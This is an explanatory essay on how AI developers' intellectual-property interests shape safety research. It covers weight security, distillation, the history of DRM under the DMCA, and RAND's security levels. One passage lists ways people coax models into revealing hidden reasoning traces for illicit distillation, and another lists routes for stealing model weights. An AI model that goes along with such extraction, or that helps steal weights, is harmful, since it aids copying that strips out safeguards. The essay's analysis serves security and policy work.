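# How Commercial Intellectual-Property Motives Shape Which AI Safety Problems Get Studied

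## What AI developers protect, and from whom

Intellectual property is the set of legal rights that let people and companies control what they have invented, written or worked out, such as a patented drug, a novel or a secret recipe. Companies that develop large AI models own a great deal of it, mostly trade secrets, and spend money to keep rivals from copying it. They also employ many of the researchers who work on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Outside researchers who want to study the most capable models usually depend on the access that developers sell or grant. A developer's interest in guarding its property can therefore affect what safety researchers work on, for better or worse. Developers often have more than one reason for secrecy, so it takes evidence to establish whether this interest affected research in a given case.

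### The assets

A language model such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT begins as an architecture, the design that determines how its calculations fit together. Training runs a very large body of text through that design and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called the model weights, until the model gives useful answers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its developer and alter it by further training. Some developers publish the weights, and anyone can then download the model, which is called an open-weight model. Others keep the weights on servers they control and sell access, so customers send in questions and receive only the outputs. Many recent models also write out some of their working before they answer, in text called the reasoning trace or chain of thought.

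*CloakLM* (2026), a paper on disguising how weights are arranged in a chip's memory, explains why someone might steal them. Training a leading model takes months of engineering, carefully chosen data and millions of dollars of computing, and the weights hold the result in compact form. A competitor with a copy could run the model, adapt it or sell access to it at almost no further cost. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes two ways weights can leak, through employees who mishandle them and through cyberattacks.

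*IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026), a survey of the field, lists architectures, training recipes and "alignment procedures" among a developer's protected assets, along with model weights. Alignment procedures are the methods that make a model behave as its developer intends, so some practical knowledge about making models safe is property that a company may prefer not to share.

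| Asset | How a developer can lose it | What protects it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | An employee leaks a copy, or an intruder breaks in | Trade secret law and technical locks; copyright is doubtful |
| Outputs | A customer collects them in bulk and trains another model on them | Terms of use and account limits; copyright probably does not apply |
| Reasoning traces | A user coaxes the model into writing out its working | Hiding the full text from users; terms of use |
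| Architecture | Staff move to a rival, or the rival arrives at the same design | Secrecy and some patents; copyright covers the code but not the idea |
| Training methods | Staff take their know-how to a new employer | Trade secret law, confidentiality clauses, some patents |
| Training data | Staff or suppliers pass it on, or a law requires disclosure | Trade secret law and contracts with suppliers |

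Developers protect their models' outputs because of distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The student picks up much of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the cost. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation is unauthorized when it breaks the teacher's terms of use, and developers also call this illicit or adversarial distillation. It can be done through an ordinary account, without a break-in. *Adversarial Distillation*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers founded, explains that the student's quality depends partly on how many outputs its makers can collect and how much computing power they have.

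Reasoning traces make especially good training material because they contain the steps as well as the result. Developers of reasoning models typically hide the full trace from users, but the Forum's brief describes how people try to extract it. They may ask the model for worked solutions to hard science problems, give it a draft chain of reasoning to correct, or ask it to grade an answer and explain its criteria. Teachers and students make similar requests for innocent reasons, so the copying is hard to detect.

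Developers thus want to keep out criminals and agents of foreign states who break in, as well as former employees and some paying customers. Those customers can include rival laboratories. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to extract Claude's capabilities, in a statement that Variant's *License to Distill* quotes.

### What the law covers

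No single legal right covers a trained model. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, lists copyright for the code, patents for eligible systems and methods, and trade secret law for weights and datasets. Copyright doesn't cover a model's overall design, because the design is an idea and copyright protects only the expression of an idea. Dreyfus' *How to protect an AI trained model* (2026), a French law firm's guide, divides the protection in much the same way and ranks trade secret protection above the rest.

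Copyright may not protect a model's weights, because it requires a human author and a training run sets the weights. The model's outputs raise the same problem. Courts have not settled either question, but *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) describes both weights and outputs as unlikely to qualify.

The remaining option is trade secret law, which protects commercially valuable information as long as its owner takes care to keep it secret. Law360's *The Pros And Cons Of Protecting AI As Trade Secrets* (2024) says this can be virtually any kind of information, including mathematical concepts and training data that copyright and patents have historically left out. An owner who shares the information freely can lose the protection, so a developer has a legal reason to restrict access apart from any fear of misuse. Mondaq's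 *Can You Keep an AI Secret* warns companies that new rules requiring disclosure for safety or oversight may conflict with trade secret protection. It also notes that applying for a patent or registering a copyright carries a risk, because either may make the work public.

Trade secret law leaves a large gap in protection against distillation. US law permits reverse engineering, which means buying a product and studying it to learn how it works. A competitor who pays for access to a model and questions it appears to be doing the same. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, a law firm's analysis, presents the counterargument that distillation reaches beyond the finished product to the model's learned reasoning. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, raises the possibility that training on a model's outputs is learning rather than theft if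 nobody owns the copyright in them.

Contracts fill some of the gap, and The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* treats them as the last real defence. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, so it is little use against a thief or someone who got the outputs second-hand.

Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that companies are turning to trade secret claims against competitors and former employees, partly because AI has so few other protections. But in June 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed the case that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had brought against OpenAI. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI staff. Because the law is so uncertain, developers have a strong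 reason to invest in technical safeguards such as encryption, hidden traces and systems that spot suspicious accounts, all of which require research.

### Two public aims

The public has its own stake in how companies guard these models, and two aims matter most here.

One aim of AI developers is to prevent catastrophic misuse, the use of AI to cause mass harm, for example with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, use filters to catch those requests, and check who holds an account. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new models because its filters, called misuse classifiers, were not yet good enough for more capable systems. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the passage.

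The other aim is preserving oversight, the ability of people inside and outside a company to see what a model does and correct it. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether developers lose control of a model depends in part on "how well we can look inside it". Anthropic, for example, decided to bring in outside evaluators, which are organizations that test a developer's models or review its safety claims. Johnson names METR, SecureBio and Accenture, which have "employee-like access" to the company's models. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but Amodei conceded in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, picked out that line as the important one.

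Outside oversight and security against attackers can conflict even where no money is at stake. A detailed account of how a filter works helps outsiders check it but also helps attackers get around it. So when a developer's secrecy hinders oversight, the reason may be security rather than commercial interest.

### Three questions and two cases

For every protective measure, it helps to ask who it keeps out, what it hides from them, and who else it hides the same thing from.

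AI developers protect their model weights from thieves, including rivals and foreign states. This security takes little access away from anyone else, since customers never had the weights and outside evaluators can still query the model or examine it on the company's premises. It also protects the public, because a thief could run the stolen model without the developer's filters and account checks, and could train it further to remove its refusals. Weight security therefore serves both the company's commercial interests and the prevention of misuse, with little loss of oversight. It can, however, delay the company's own work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it had held up the first stage of training a new model for over a month to strengthen its defences against weight theft.

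A developer may hide the full text of a model's reasoning trace to stop others from training a rival model on it. Because the developer cannot easily tell those people from its other users, it hides the text from all of them. Customers then cannot use the trace to learn why the model gave a certain answer, and independent researchers cannot check it for signs of deception. The company's own staff can still read the trace, and some oversight remains if the company chooses to show it to selected evaluators. Hiding the trace may also limit misuse, since a student model trained on the trace may acquire dangerous abilities without the teacher's safeguards. Protecting the trace may still conflict with oversight, to a degree that depends on who else can read it.

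### How a motive reaches research

In both cases the developer profits from the measure it defends on grounds of safety, but that does not make the safety argument false. The claim that stolen weights are dangerous can be tested by looking at what a thief could do with them, regardless of what their owner earns from them. Even if the safety argument is sound, the company may have acted for other reasons.

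Motives inside a company are usually mixed. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing to sell shares to the public, describes a legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against those of the people the company affects and against a stated public benefit, the responsible development of AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, accepts that a race "spurred by commercial incentives" can make the risks of AI worse. He also maintains, in the November essay, that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Both statements can be true, but neither shows what motivated a particular decision.

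The most obvious way a commercial motive can shape research is by funding work on some problems. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model until January, at least six weeks later than planned. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) reports that the delay was meant to improve weight security and alignment, and that technical staff were moving to safeguards work. Amodei said no specific incident prompted the delay, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This is a large commitment to a problem where the company's interest and the public's coincide. To show that the commercial interest made the difference, one would have to check whether an equally serious problem with no property at stake received a similar commitment.

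The motive to protect intellectual property can also make a problem hard to study. Direct evidence is unusual, but Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, in which university researchers score the company's disclosures, contains some. On eleven of the first eighteen questions, all of them about training data, Anthropic called the information proprietary and said it was withholding it "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". The items include the size of the dataset, the languages in it and the purpose of the synthetic data (text that other models wrote). Anthropic added that disclosing its licensed sources would not necessarily make development more responsible. That may well be right for a list of suppliers, but it is less convincing for the make-up of the whole dataset, because anyone tracing a model's bad behaviour to its training data needs to know what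 the data contained. Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models* observes that regulators cannot easily audit everything that went into a model either, although European data protection law gives individuals a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" even against a claim of trade secrecy.

The third way commercial motives shape safety research concerns what people call a safety problem. Variant quotes Anthropic as complaining that competitors could use distillation to acquire powerful capabilities "at a fraction of the cost" of developing them. The Frontier Model Forum describes distillation as a growing concern for AI safety and security because the copies may lack safeguards. Both descriptions can fit the same act of copying. The description a company uses affects whether it funds work against distillation from its budget for protecting the business or its budget for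 safety, and whether a researcher who studies distillation counts as working on business protection or on safety.

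## How copy protection steered computer security research

Other companies wanted protection from their own customers before AI developers did. In the 1990s, record labels, film studios and software companies began looking for ways to stop people from copying what they had bought. They settled on digital rights management (DRM), technical locks that control how buyers can use or copy digital works. DRM gave security researchers new problems to work on, and a 1998 US law made some of those problems legally risky to study. Many of the letters, court papers and first-hand accounts are now public, so it is possible to trace how a commercial motive affected a field of research.

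### Money for locks

A digital watermark is a slight change to a recording or picture that software can detect but people can't hear or see. It carries information, such as a rule against copying. The idea dates to at least 1954, according to *The first 50 years of electronic watermarking* (2002), which attributes the surge of interest in the 1990s largely to worries about piracy. The scientific index INSPEC listed two publications on digital watermarking in 1992, 13 in 1995 and 103 in 1998. The first academic conference on information hiding took place in 1996. *The information hiding homepage*, a guide to the field, gives concern over copyright as the main driving force.

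Several media companies withheld films from the new DVD format until there was a way to prevent copying, and in 1996 film studios, electronics makers and computer companies formed a joint group to work on one. The timing fits the explanation that commercial demand led researchers to study watermarking, and so do researchers' own accounts of the field. But they might have studied it anyway, because digital audio and video were new and posed interesting problems in signal processing.

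At a 1996 conference, David Aucsmith of Intel presented a design for tamper-resistant software, which resists attempts to read or alter its code. Security research had mostly tried to protect a computer's owner from outsiders, but here the likely attacker was the owner, who could inspect everything on the machine.

Trusted computing, a project of Microsoft, Intel, IBM, HP and AMD, moved part of copy protection into hardware. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security researcher, explains how it works in *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003). When the computer starts, a chip stores a short number calculated from the machine's hardware and software. If the number matches an approved configuration, the chip releases the keys that decrypt protected files. The chip can also certify the configuration to a remote server. Disney's server, for example, could check that a PC was running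 an approved player before sending it a film, and the chip would release the key only to that player.

Anderson says the original motive was DRM. Intel wanted the PC to be the centre of home entertainment and feared that studios would favour other devices if PCs couldn't protect films. Microsoft also stood to gain from less software piracy and from making it harder for customers to switch to a rival's products. He traces the underlying science further back, to a 1972 paper for the US Air Force and to work on secure start-up that grew out of a project at the National Security Agency in 1994. On his account, companies took up existing military research and directed it towards the home computer.

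His main objection was that trusted computing would protect software vendors and the entertainment industry from the user, but do little against the viruses, spam and breaches of privacy that worried users. He also argued that whoever controlled the approved list would gain great power over what people could run and read. He reports a milder view from Roger Needham, who directed Microsoft's research in Europe and thought it sometimes made sense to constrain the user, such as by preventing a car's owner from winding back the odometer before a sale. Other defenders compared the chip to encryption, which people can use well or badly.

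### A law against breaking locks

Copyright owners also wanted legal backing for their digital locks, and Congress provided it in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. Section 1201, reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 12*, forbids anyone to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, which means bypassing, removing or disabling the measure. The section also bans making or distributing tools for doing so. A researcher who takes a lock apart to see whether it is safe may have to do what the law prohibits, even with no interest in the music or film it protects.

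Legislators worried that the Act would chill legitimate encryption research, according to a later study by the U.S. Copyright Office, which concluded that it was too early to judge the effects. The Act contains narrow exceptions for encryption research and security testing, but the National Research Council's *The Digital Dilemma* (2000) noted that distributing a tool seemed to be illegal even where an exception allowed circumvention itself. The Librarian of Congress can grant further exemptions every three years, but these cover only circumvention, not the distribution of tools.

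#### The music industry's challenge

In September 2000, the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of music and technology companies, invited the public to break six of its technologies within about three weeks. Four were watermarks. For each watermark, entrants received one song both with and without the mark, and a second song only with it. They had to remove the mark from the second song without spoiling the sound, and could check online whether they had succeeded.

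Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, took part with colleagues there and at Rice University and Xerox. *Reading Between the Lines*, the team's paper (Craver, McGregor et al.), describes how they defeated all four watermarks. They compared the marked and unmarked versions of a song to find what had changed. One scheme added short bursts of sound around 1,350 hertz, so they filtered out that frequency or shifted the pitch by about a quarter-tone. Another hid a changing pattern of echoes, and the team found what appeared to be the same scheme already published in patent records.

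The terms of the challenge had restricted the research. Entrants who wanted a share of the prize had to sign away their right to discuss their findings, so the team gave up the money. The terms also allowed use of the music files only during the three-week challenge, so Craver and colleagues had to leave some results incomplete. They pointed out that a real pirate would presumably ignore such an agreement.

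The team planned to present the paper at an information hiding workshop in Pittsburgh in April 2001. On 9 April Matthew Oppenheim, the SDMI Foundation's lawyer, wrote that disclosing their findings "could subject you and your research team to actions" under the DMCA, as Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks* reports. Felten withdrew the paper on 26 April. In his statement, *Reading Between the Lines* (2001), he told the workshop that the reviewers had "enthusiastically recommended" publication.

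The researchers then sued for a ruling that their work was lawful. The recording industry's trade association said it had no plan to sue them, and Craver presented the paper that August at the USENIX Security Symposium in Washington. IT World Canada reports that Felten called this a partial victory because he expected the organizations behind the threat to keep trying. In the same lawsuit, the Justice Department sided with the researchers on the main point. Mulligan and Perzanowski (2007), in *The Magnificence of the Disaster*, quote its view that the DMCA "simply does not apply" to scientists studying access controls, though it left room to prosecute someone who published instructions for the express purpose of breaking a lock.

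The threat delayed publication by less than four months, but it may have had a longer effect on the people involved. At least one of the researchers decided to give up work in the field, according to *Unintended Consequences*, a catalogue of DMCA disputes by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). The EFF is a campaign group whose lawyers represented Felten.

#### The arrest of Dmitry Sklyarov

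In July 2001, between Felten's withdrawal and the Washington conference, US authorities arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer who had just spoken at the DEF CON security conference in Las Vegas. He had worked on a program that converted Adobe's electronic books into ordinary PDF files, removing the publishers' restrictions. EFF reports that he spent several weeks in jail and had to stay in the United States for five months, although nobody accused him of infringing a copyright. Prosecutors let him go home and charged his employer, ElcomSoft, instead. A jury acquitted the company in December 2002.

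The Felten and Sklyarov cases alarmed other researchers. EFF's catalogue includes these examples:

| Researcher | Subject | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|
| Niels Ferguson | A major flaw in Intel's HDCP video encryption | He did not publish it on his website, because he often travelled to the US |
| An anonymous programmer | A flaw in Microsoft's e-book lock | The programmer kept the results private |
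| Fred Cohen | Forensix, software for gathering digital evidence | He removed it from his website |
| Dug Song | Network security | He removed material from his website |
| Andrew Huang | Flaws in Microsoft's Xbox console, from his doctoral research | One publisher dropped his book; he published it himself months later, and another publisher then took it on |

The next information hiding workshop met in the Netherlands, and EFF attributes the choice of a venue outside the US to the threat against Felten's team. EFF compiled its catalogue to argue for changing the law, so the catalogue leaves out researchers who carried on undisturbed. But its cases are specific, and most of the people in them gave the DMCA as their reason. Cohen's software had nothing to do with copying films or music, which suggests that the fear spread well beyond work on the copy protection the law was meant to defend.

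#### The Sony BMG discs

In 2005, copy protection on music CDs put the public at risk while the researchers who knew about it were talking to lawyers. Sony BMG, then the world's second largest record label, had put two systems from outside vendors on its CDs. Halderman and Felten's *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode* reports more than 4.7 million discs with the first, XCP, and over 20 million with the second, MediaMax. Putting one of these discs into a Windows computer installed software that blocked other programs from copying the music.

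XCP also installed a rootkit, which is software that hides files and running programs from the computer's user and operating system. It hid anything whose name began with a certain prefix, so a virus writer could hide a file by adding that prefix to its name. MediaMax had no rootkit, but it installed part of itself before asking for permission and left it there even if the user refused. Sony BMG later offered uninstallers for both systems, but these let malicious websites run code on the user's computer.

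J. Alex Halderman, a Princeton graduate student, and Felten learned of problems with XCP almost a month before the public did. In their request for an exemption, quoted in Freedom to Tinker's *The DMCA Should Not Protect Spyware*, they say they delayed publication to get legal advice and that the delay left "millions of consumers at risk for weeks longer than necessary". Halderman had reason to be careful, because SunnComm, the maker of MediaMax, had threatened to sue him over a 2003 paper showing that a user could defeat MediaMax by holding down the Shift key. SunnComm backed down under public criticism.

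Their statement supported a request to change the rules, and Mulligan and Perzanowski, who tell the same story, were their lawyers. Even so, they are the best source on why they waited. It is less certain that the public would otherwise have heard a month earlier, because F-Secure, a Finnish security company, also kept quiet, apparently because security companies commonly give a vendor time to fix a flaw before publishing it. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Spyware Scandal* (2006) recounts that John Guarino, a computer technician in New York, found the rootkit on clients' machines and sent his logs to F-Secure. F-Secure alerted Sony BMG on 4 October and sent a full warning on 17 October. By F-Secure's account, XCP's maker replied that there was no real problem because so few people knew.

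Mark Russinovich, a security expert, found the rootkit on his own computer and, without stopping to consult lawyers, made it public on his blog on 31 October. Sony BMG announced a recall in mid-November. By the researchers' own account, legal worry delayed one warning, though some of those weeks might have passed anyway under ordinary practice.

The security-testing exception was little help to Halderman and Felten. Mulligan and Perzanowski explain that it covers "accessing a computer, computer system, or computer network", which may not include disabling a lock that protects someone else's music on a disc. It also favours testing that serves the owner of the tested machine, but Halderman and Felten wanted to warn everybody.

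#### The research exemptions

The law changed slowly. Felten asked for research exemptions in 2000 and 2003 without success. After the Sony BMG affair, the Copyright Office granted a temporary exemption, but only for research on CD copy protection with security flaws, which covered little beyond cases like Sony BMG's.

A broader exemption, issued in October 2015, allowed good-faith security research on consumer devices, voting machines, cars and other land vehicles, and some medical devices. Most of it took effect only a year later, and researchers had to work in a controlled environment and obey every other applicable law. In 2018 the Librarian of Congress removed the list of permitted devices and relaxed the rule on where researchers could work. This let them study many more kinds of locked software, but they still had no general right to distribute the tools they used.

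### Why the locks kept failing

All this legal effort protected locks that worked badly, for reasons computer scientists had set out by 2002. That year, Biddle, England and two colleagues at Microsoft presented *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*. They used "darknet" to mean all the ways people share digital content, from file-sharing networks to copied discs and emailed passwords. The paper assumes that some buyers of any widely sold work will get it into a form they can copy, that people will copy things they want if they can, and that fast connections link these people to one another. Most of them therefore never need to break a lock, because they can get a copy from someone who already has.

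A lock on a mass-market disc is likely to be broken even if each buyer has little chance of breaking it. If each buyer of the 4.7 million XCP discs had an independent one-in-a-million chance, the probability that at least one would succeed would be 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^4,700,000, or about 99%. In practice, copiers had far better odds because they could use a Mac, where the protection didn't start automatically.

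Halderman and Felten argued that the labels had aims other than stopping online piracy. Industry rhetoric often focused on piracy, but no lock on a CD could stop it, and both researchers believed the decision-makers knew this. The software let buyers burn three copies, which they could give to friends in breach of copyright, but blocked them from transferring songs to an iPod, which was legal. Another part of Sony sold music players that competed with Apple's. Controlling such uses could also let a label charge extra for them. The software's behavior is useful evidence about motive because it doesn't depend on what its makers said.

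The vendors were small start-ups with less reputation to lose than Sony BMG, and they gained from having their software on as many computers as possible, which made it more attractive to other labels. Halderman and Felten argue that these incentives made the vendors more willing to take risks with customers' security. Sony BMG probably knew too little about the technology to stop them.

A second technical problem was that a music player on a customer's computer has to use the key that decrypts the song, and the customer can examine the player. The obvious remedy is obfuscation, rewriting a program so that it does the same job but nobody can understand the code. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2007, first circulated in 2001), Barak, Goldreich and colleagues defined the ideal result as a "virtual black box", a program whose code reveals nothing beyond what can be learned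 by sending it inputs and looking at the outputs. They proved that no method can achieve this for every program.

The core of the proof is a pair of small programs that share two long random secrets, *a* and *b*:

- The first program outputs *b* if its input is *a*, and outputs 0 for anything else.
- The second program takes another program as its input and runs it on *a*. It outputs 1 if the answer is *b*, and 0 otherwise.

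Someone who has the code of both programs can feed the first into the second and get 1. This works however thoroughly the code has been scrambled, because scrambling must leave a program's behaviour unchanged. Someone who can only send inputs has no code to feed in, and would have to guess the secrets to write a program that passes the test. If *a* is *k* bits long, each guess at it has a 1 in 2^*k* chance of being right. To this person, the first program looks the same as one that always outputs 0, but someone with the code can tell them apart at once. So for these programs, having the code always reveals something that outside access doesn't.

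A contributor to a cryptography mailing list, quoted in *crypto question* (Daw, 2002), pointed out that the result doesn't necessarily apply to the programs people want to hide in practice, because the proof relies on specially built examples. Cryptographers have since found ways to meet a weaker standard of obfuscation, though these are too slow for most software. But the proof did rule out a general-purpose scrambler that a company could run on any player and trust completely, so vendors had to hope that their particular program would be hard enough to read.

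### By-products, and research that never happened

Some of the research that DRM encouraged proved useful for other purposes. In 2003, Anderson listed ARM's TrustZone, a protected area inside a processor, among the new trusted-computing features. Phone makers have since used it to guard payment keys and fingerprint data. Security chips in PCs hold the keys for disk encryption, which protects the owner of a stolen laptop. Remote certification, which would have let Disney inspect a customer's PC, now lets a customer check a rented server before sending it private data. Anderson's question about whom the security serves still applies, but the answer for the same hardware can vary with who holds the keys and who writes the approved list.

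Watermarking found other uses, such as tracking broadcasts and marking AI-generated images. Copy protection also gave independent researchers a lot to analyze. Halderman and Felten's security research on the Sony BMG discs, for example, exists because of DRM, although no record company would have chosen to fund it.

The losses are much harder to count, because nobody can list the projects that people never started. Mulligan and Perzanowski argue that the threat and cost of litigation are enough to "alter research agendas", even where the researcher would win. That is plausible, and Ferguson's decision fits it. But in the best-known disputes researchers eventually published their work, and SunnComm and the SDMI both backed down. A sceptic could say that the DMCA caused a handful of ugly episodes while the field kept growing.

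A fair test would compare research on systems that section 1201 covered with research on similar systems that it didn't, before and after the exemptions. Interest in the security of cars and connected devices was already rising fast by the time of the 2015 exemption, so it would be hard to attribute a later jump in publications to the change in the law. The evidence suggests that the DMCA delayed some identifiable work and pushed at least a few people out of the area, but the size of the total effect is unknown.

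### How far the comparison with AI holds

For AI developers, as for record labels, the suspected copier is a paying customer, so measures against copying also affect ordinary users and researchers. The terms of use for AI models are a counterpart to the SDMI's click-through terms. In both industries, such terms restrict honest researchers more than determined copiers.

AI developers, however, have a better argument for secrecy than the record industry had. A copied song endangers nobody, and the copy protection on Sony BMG's discs was itself the danger, so the public had no safety interest in keeping it intact. The public does have a safety interest in preventing the theft of AI models. Deciding whether to publish a flaw is also harder in AI, because revealing a way past a model's safeguards could do far more damage than Felten's paper, which could at worst help people copy music.

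Unlike a CD, which has to play in the buyer's home, an AI model can stay on its developer's server and send out only its answers. Because the customer never holds the code, the developer gets the black box that Barak and colleagues proved no obfuscator could provide for every program. But a black box doesn't protect against distillation, which needs only the model's outputs. Developers of open-weight models face the same problem as CD publishers, because anyone who has the model can examine the protections built into it.

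The darknet argument applies almost unchanged to stolen weights. Once someone posts a copy online, others can pass it on without breaking in again, although running a large model takes expensive hardware. The argument applies less well to distillation, because each successful question yields only one answer and a copier needs a great many. A developer that limits bulk collection can therefore make a real difference even if some attempts succeed, whereas copy protection on a song had to stop every attempt to be effective.

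Keeping an AI model on a server makes outside research harder. Guarino found the rootkit because it was on his clients' computers, and Halderman and Felten could buy the discs in a shop and take the software apart. Sony BMG could threaten them but couldn't take the discs back. A researcher who studies a hosted model sees only what its developer chooses to send, and the developer can close the researcher's account. Researchers asked in 2024 for a section 1201 exemption for work on AI, but permission to bypass access controls does not oblige a company to give researchers access to its model.

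## Securing model weights against theft

Keeping a model on a server protects it only as long as nobody breaks in and copies the weights. The developer and the public both want to prevent that, but they may want different amounts of security.

### Routes to the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the nonprofit US research organization RAND, lists 38 ways to steal or imitate a model, in nine categories. It draws on known attacks and interviews with 32 experts, many of them senior staff at leading AI companies. An attacker can exploit a software flaw to run code on the company's machines, log in with stolen credentials, break the system that controls access, or find a way around it. The other categories are attacks on specialized AI software and models, eavesdropping and other ways into isolated networks, physical break-ins, attacks through suppliers, and bribery or extortion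 of staff. The list also includes distillation, which means training another model to imitate the original's outputs.

A thief would probably combine several of these. They might trick an employee into giving away a password, use the account to gain wider permissions, find a spare copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server and send it out. Some tools are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Extra spending on one category doesn't make up for a gap in another. Strong encryption, for example, won't stop an employee who has permission to read the weights.

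Neither of the two leaks of capable models that RAND cites required a break-in. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. In January 2024 Mistral, a French developer, blamed an employee of one of its customers for leaking a model.

Weights are easier to guard than some other secrets. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture, and many staff need to know it. Few people need to read all the weights, and the files are large, which slows a thief down. If a device let only one megabyte a second leave a server, the server could still send more than 100,000 words of text every second, but a one-terabyte file would take over 11 days. An attacker might still compress the file, find another way out or stay hidden long enough to finish. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others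 thought they would do little except obstruct legitimate work.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorted attackers into five groups by resources and skill, and described the level of security needed to stop each group. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target | Multifactor login, basic access controls |
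| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks | Weights only on servers, a record of every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; approval by several people; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Limits on output built into hardware, confidential computing, four layers |
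| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

Confidential computing keeps data encrypted in a computer's memory and decrypts it only inside a protected part of the processor, so someone who controls the rest of the machine can't simply read the weights while the model is running.

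The burden rises steeply at the highest security levels. Even SL4 requires large sacrifices of convenience and productivity, and RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Some of the necessary equipment didn't exist, and building it would probably require help from national security agencies.

These levels are based on expert judgement, and the experts agreed far more about the lower levels than the higher ones. Some believed that the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

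### Where developers stand

Several developers have safety policies that call for stronger security as their models become more dangerous. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in February 2025, used RAND's scale to recommend roughly SL2 for models that could give substantial help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. SL2 is below the level RAND considers necessary against industrial spies, so a company that wanted only to keep its secrets from competitors would have a reason to exceed the framework's SL2 recommendation.

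Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company described more than 100 controls, including two-person approval for sensitive access and limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights. The standard was meant mainly to protect against sophisticated attackers outside government. It excluded state programmes that specifically target the company and, after a change the same month, insiders with lasting access to systems that process the weights. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so Anthropic's standard was weaker on that point.

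The public evidence for 2026 is thinner. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to research methods and know-how. It finds that the lower levels match good industry practice, which most leading developers "might already be implementing". That uncertainty is understandable, since companies have good reason not to publish details of their defences.

Johnson (2026), in *All the security risks Anthropic is worried about before its IPO*, reports that Anthropic admitted in its filing to sell shares that it had gone ahead with projects despite "known limitations or gaps in our defenses", and that it might do so again. The company also wrote that it has to balance safety against commercial objectives and competitive pressure. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, told Johnson that Anthropic was moving about as fast as it could despite the risks it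 had listed. He said the company justifies this by arguing that nobody can make AI safe from second place. Being ahead may give a company more influence over safety, but a company that accepts this argument has a reason to tolerate gaps that would take a long time to close.

### Why a company may stop too early

A company can take theft seriously and still spend less on preventing it than the public would want. A simple model shows why. The figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Let *x* be the amount a company spends on security, and let the probability of theft be

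*p* = 0.2 · exp(−*x*/*k*), with *k* = $50 million.

With no spending, the chance of theft is 20%. Each further $50 million cuts whatever risk remains by about 63%, so the first millions achieve the most. If a theft would cost *L*, the total expected cost is *x* + *L* · *p*. The best choice is to keep spending until one more dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. Setting the derivative to zero gives

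*x* = *k* · ln(0.2*L*/*k*), which leaves a risk of *p* = *k*/*L*.

Suppose the risk of theft starts at 20% and falls by a factor of e for every $50 million spent on security. If the company itself would lose $5 billion, it should spend $50 million × ln 20, or about $150 million, which leaves a 1% risk. If society as a whole, including the company, would lose $100 billion, the right sum is $50 million × ln 400, or about $300 million, which leaves a 0.05% risk.

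| Spending | Chance of theft | Company's expected loss | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| $150 million | 1% | $50 million | $1 billion |
| $300 million | 0.05% | $2.5 million | $50 million |

Spending a second $150 million on security reduces society's expected losses by $950 million, but the company's by less than $48 million. A company that considers only its own finances will stop at the first $150 million, even though it wants to prevent theft as the public does.

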